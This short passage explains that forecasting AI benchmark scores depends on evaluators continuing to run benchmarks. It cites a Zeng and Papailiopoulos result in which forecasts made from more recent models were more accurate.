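Forecasts also depend on other people continuing to run benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of their models from either the oldest or the middle third, and the forecasts from the middle third were significantly better. If most evaluators replaced their runs with forecasts, the public matrix would gradually contain fewer recent scores, which make forecasts more accurate.
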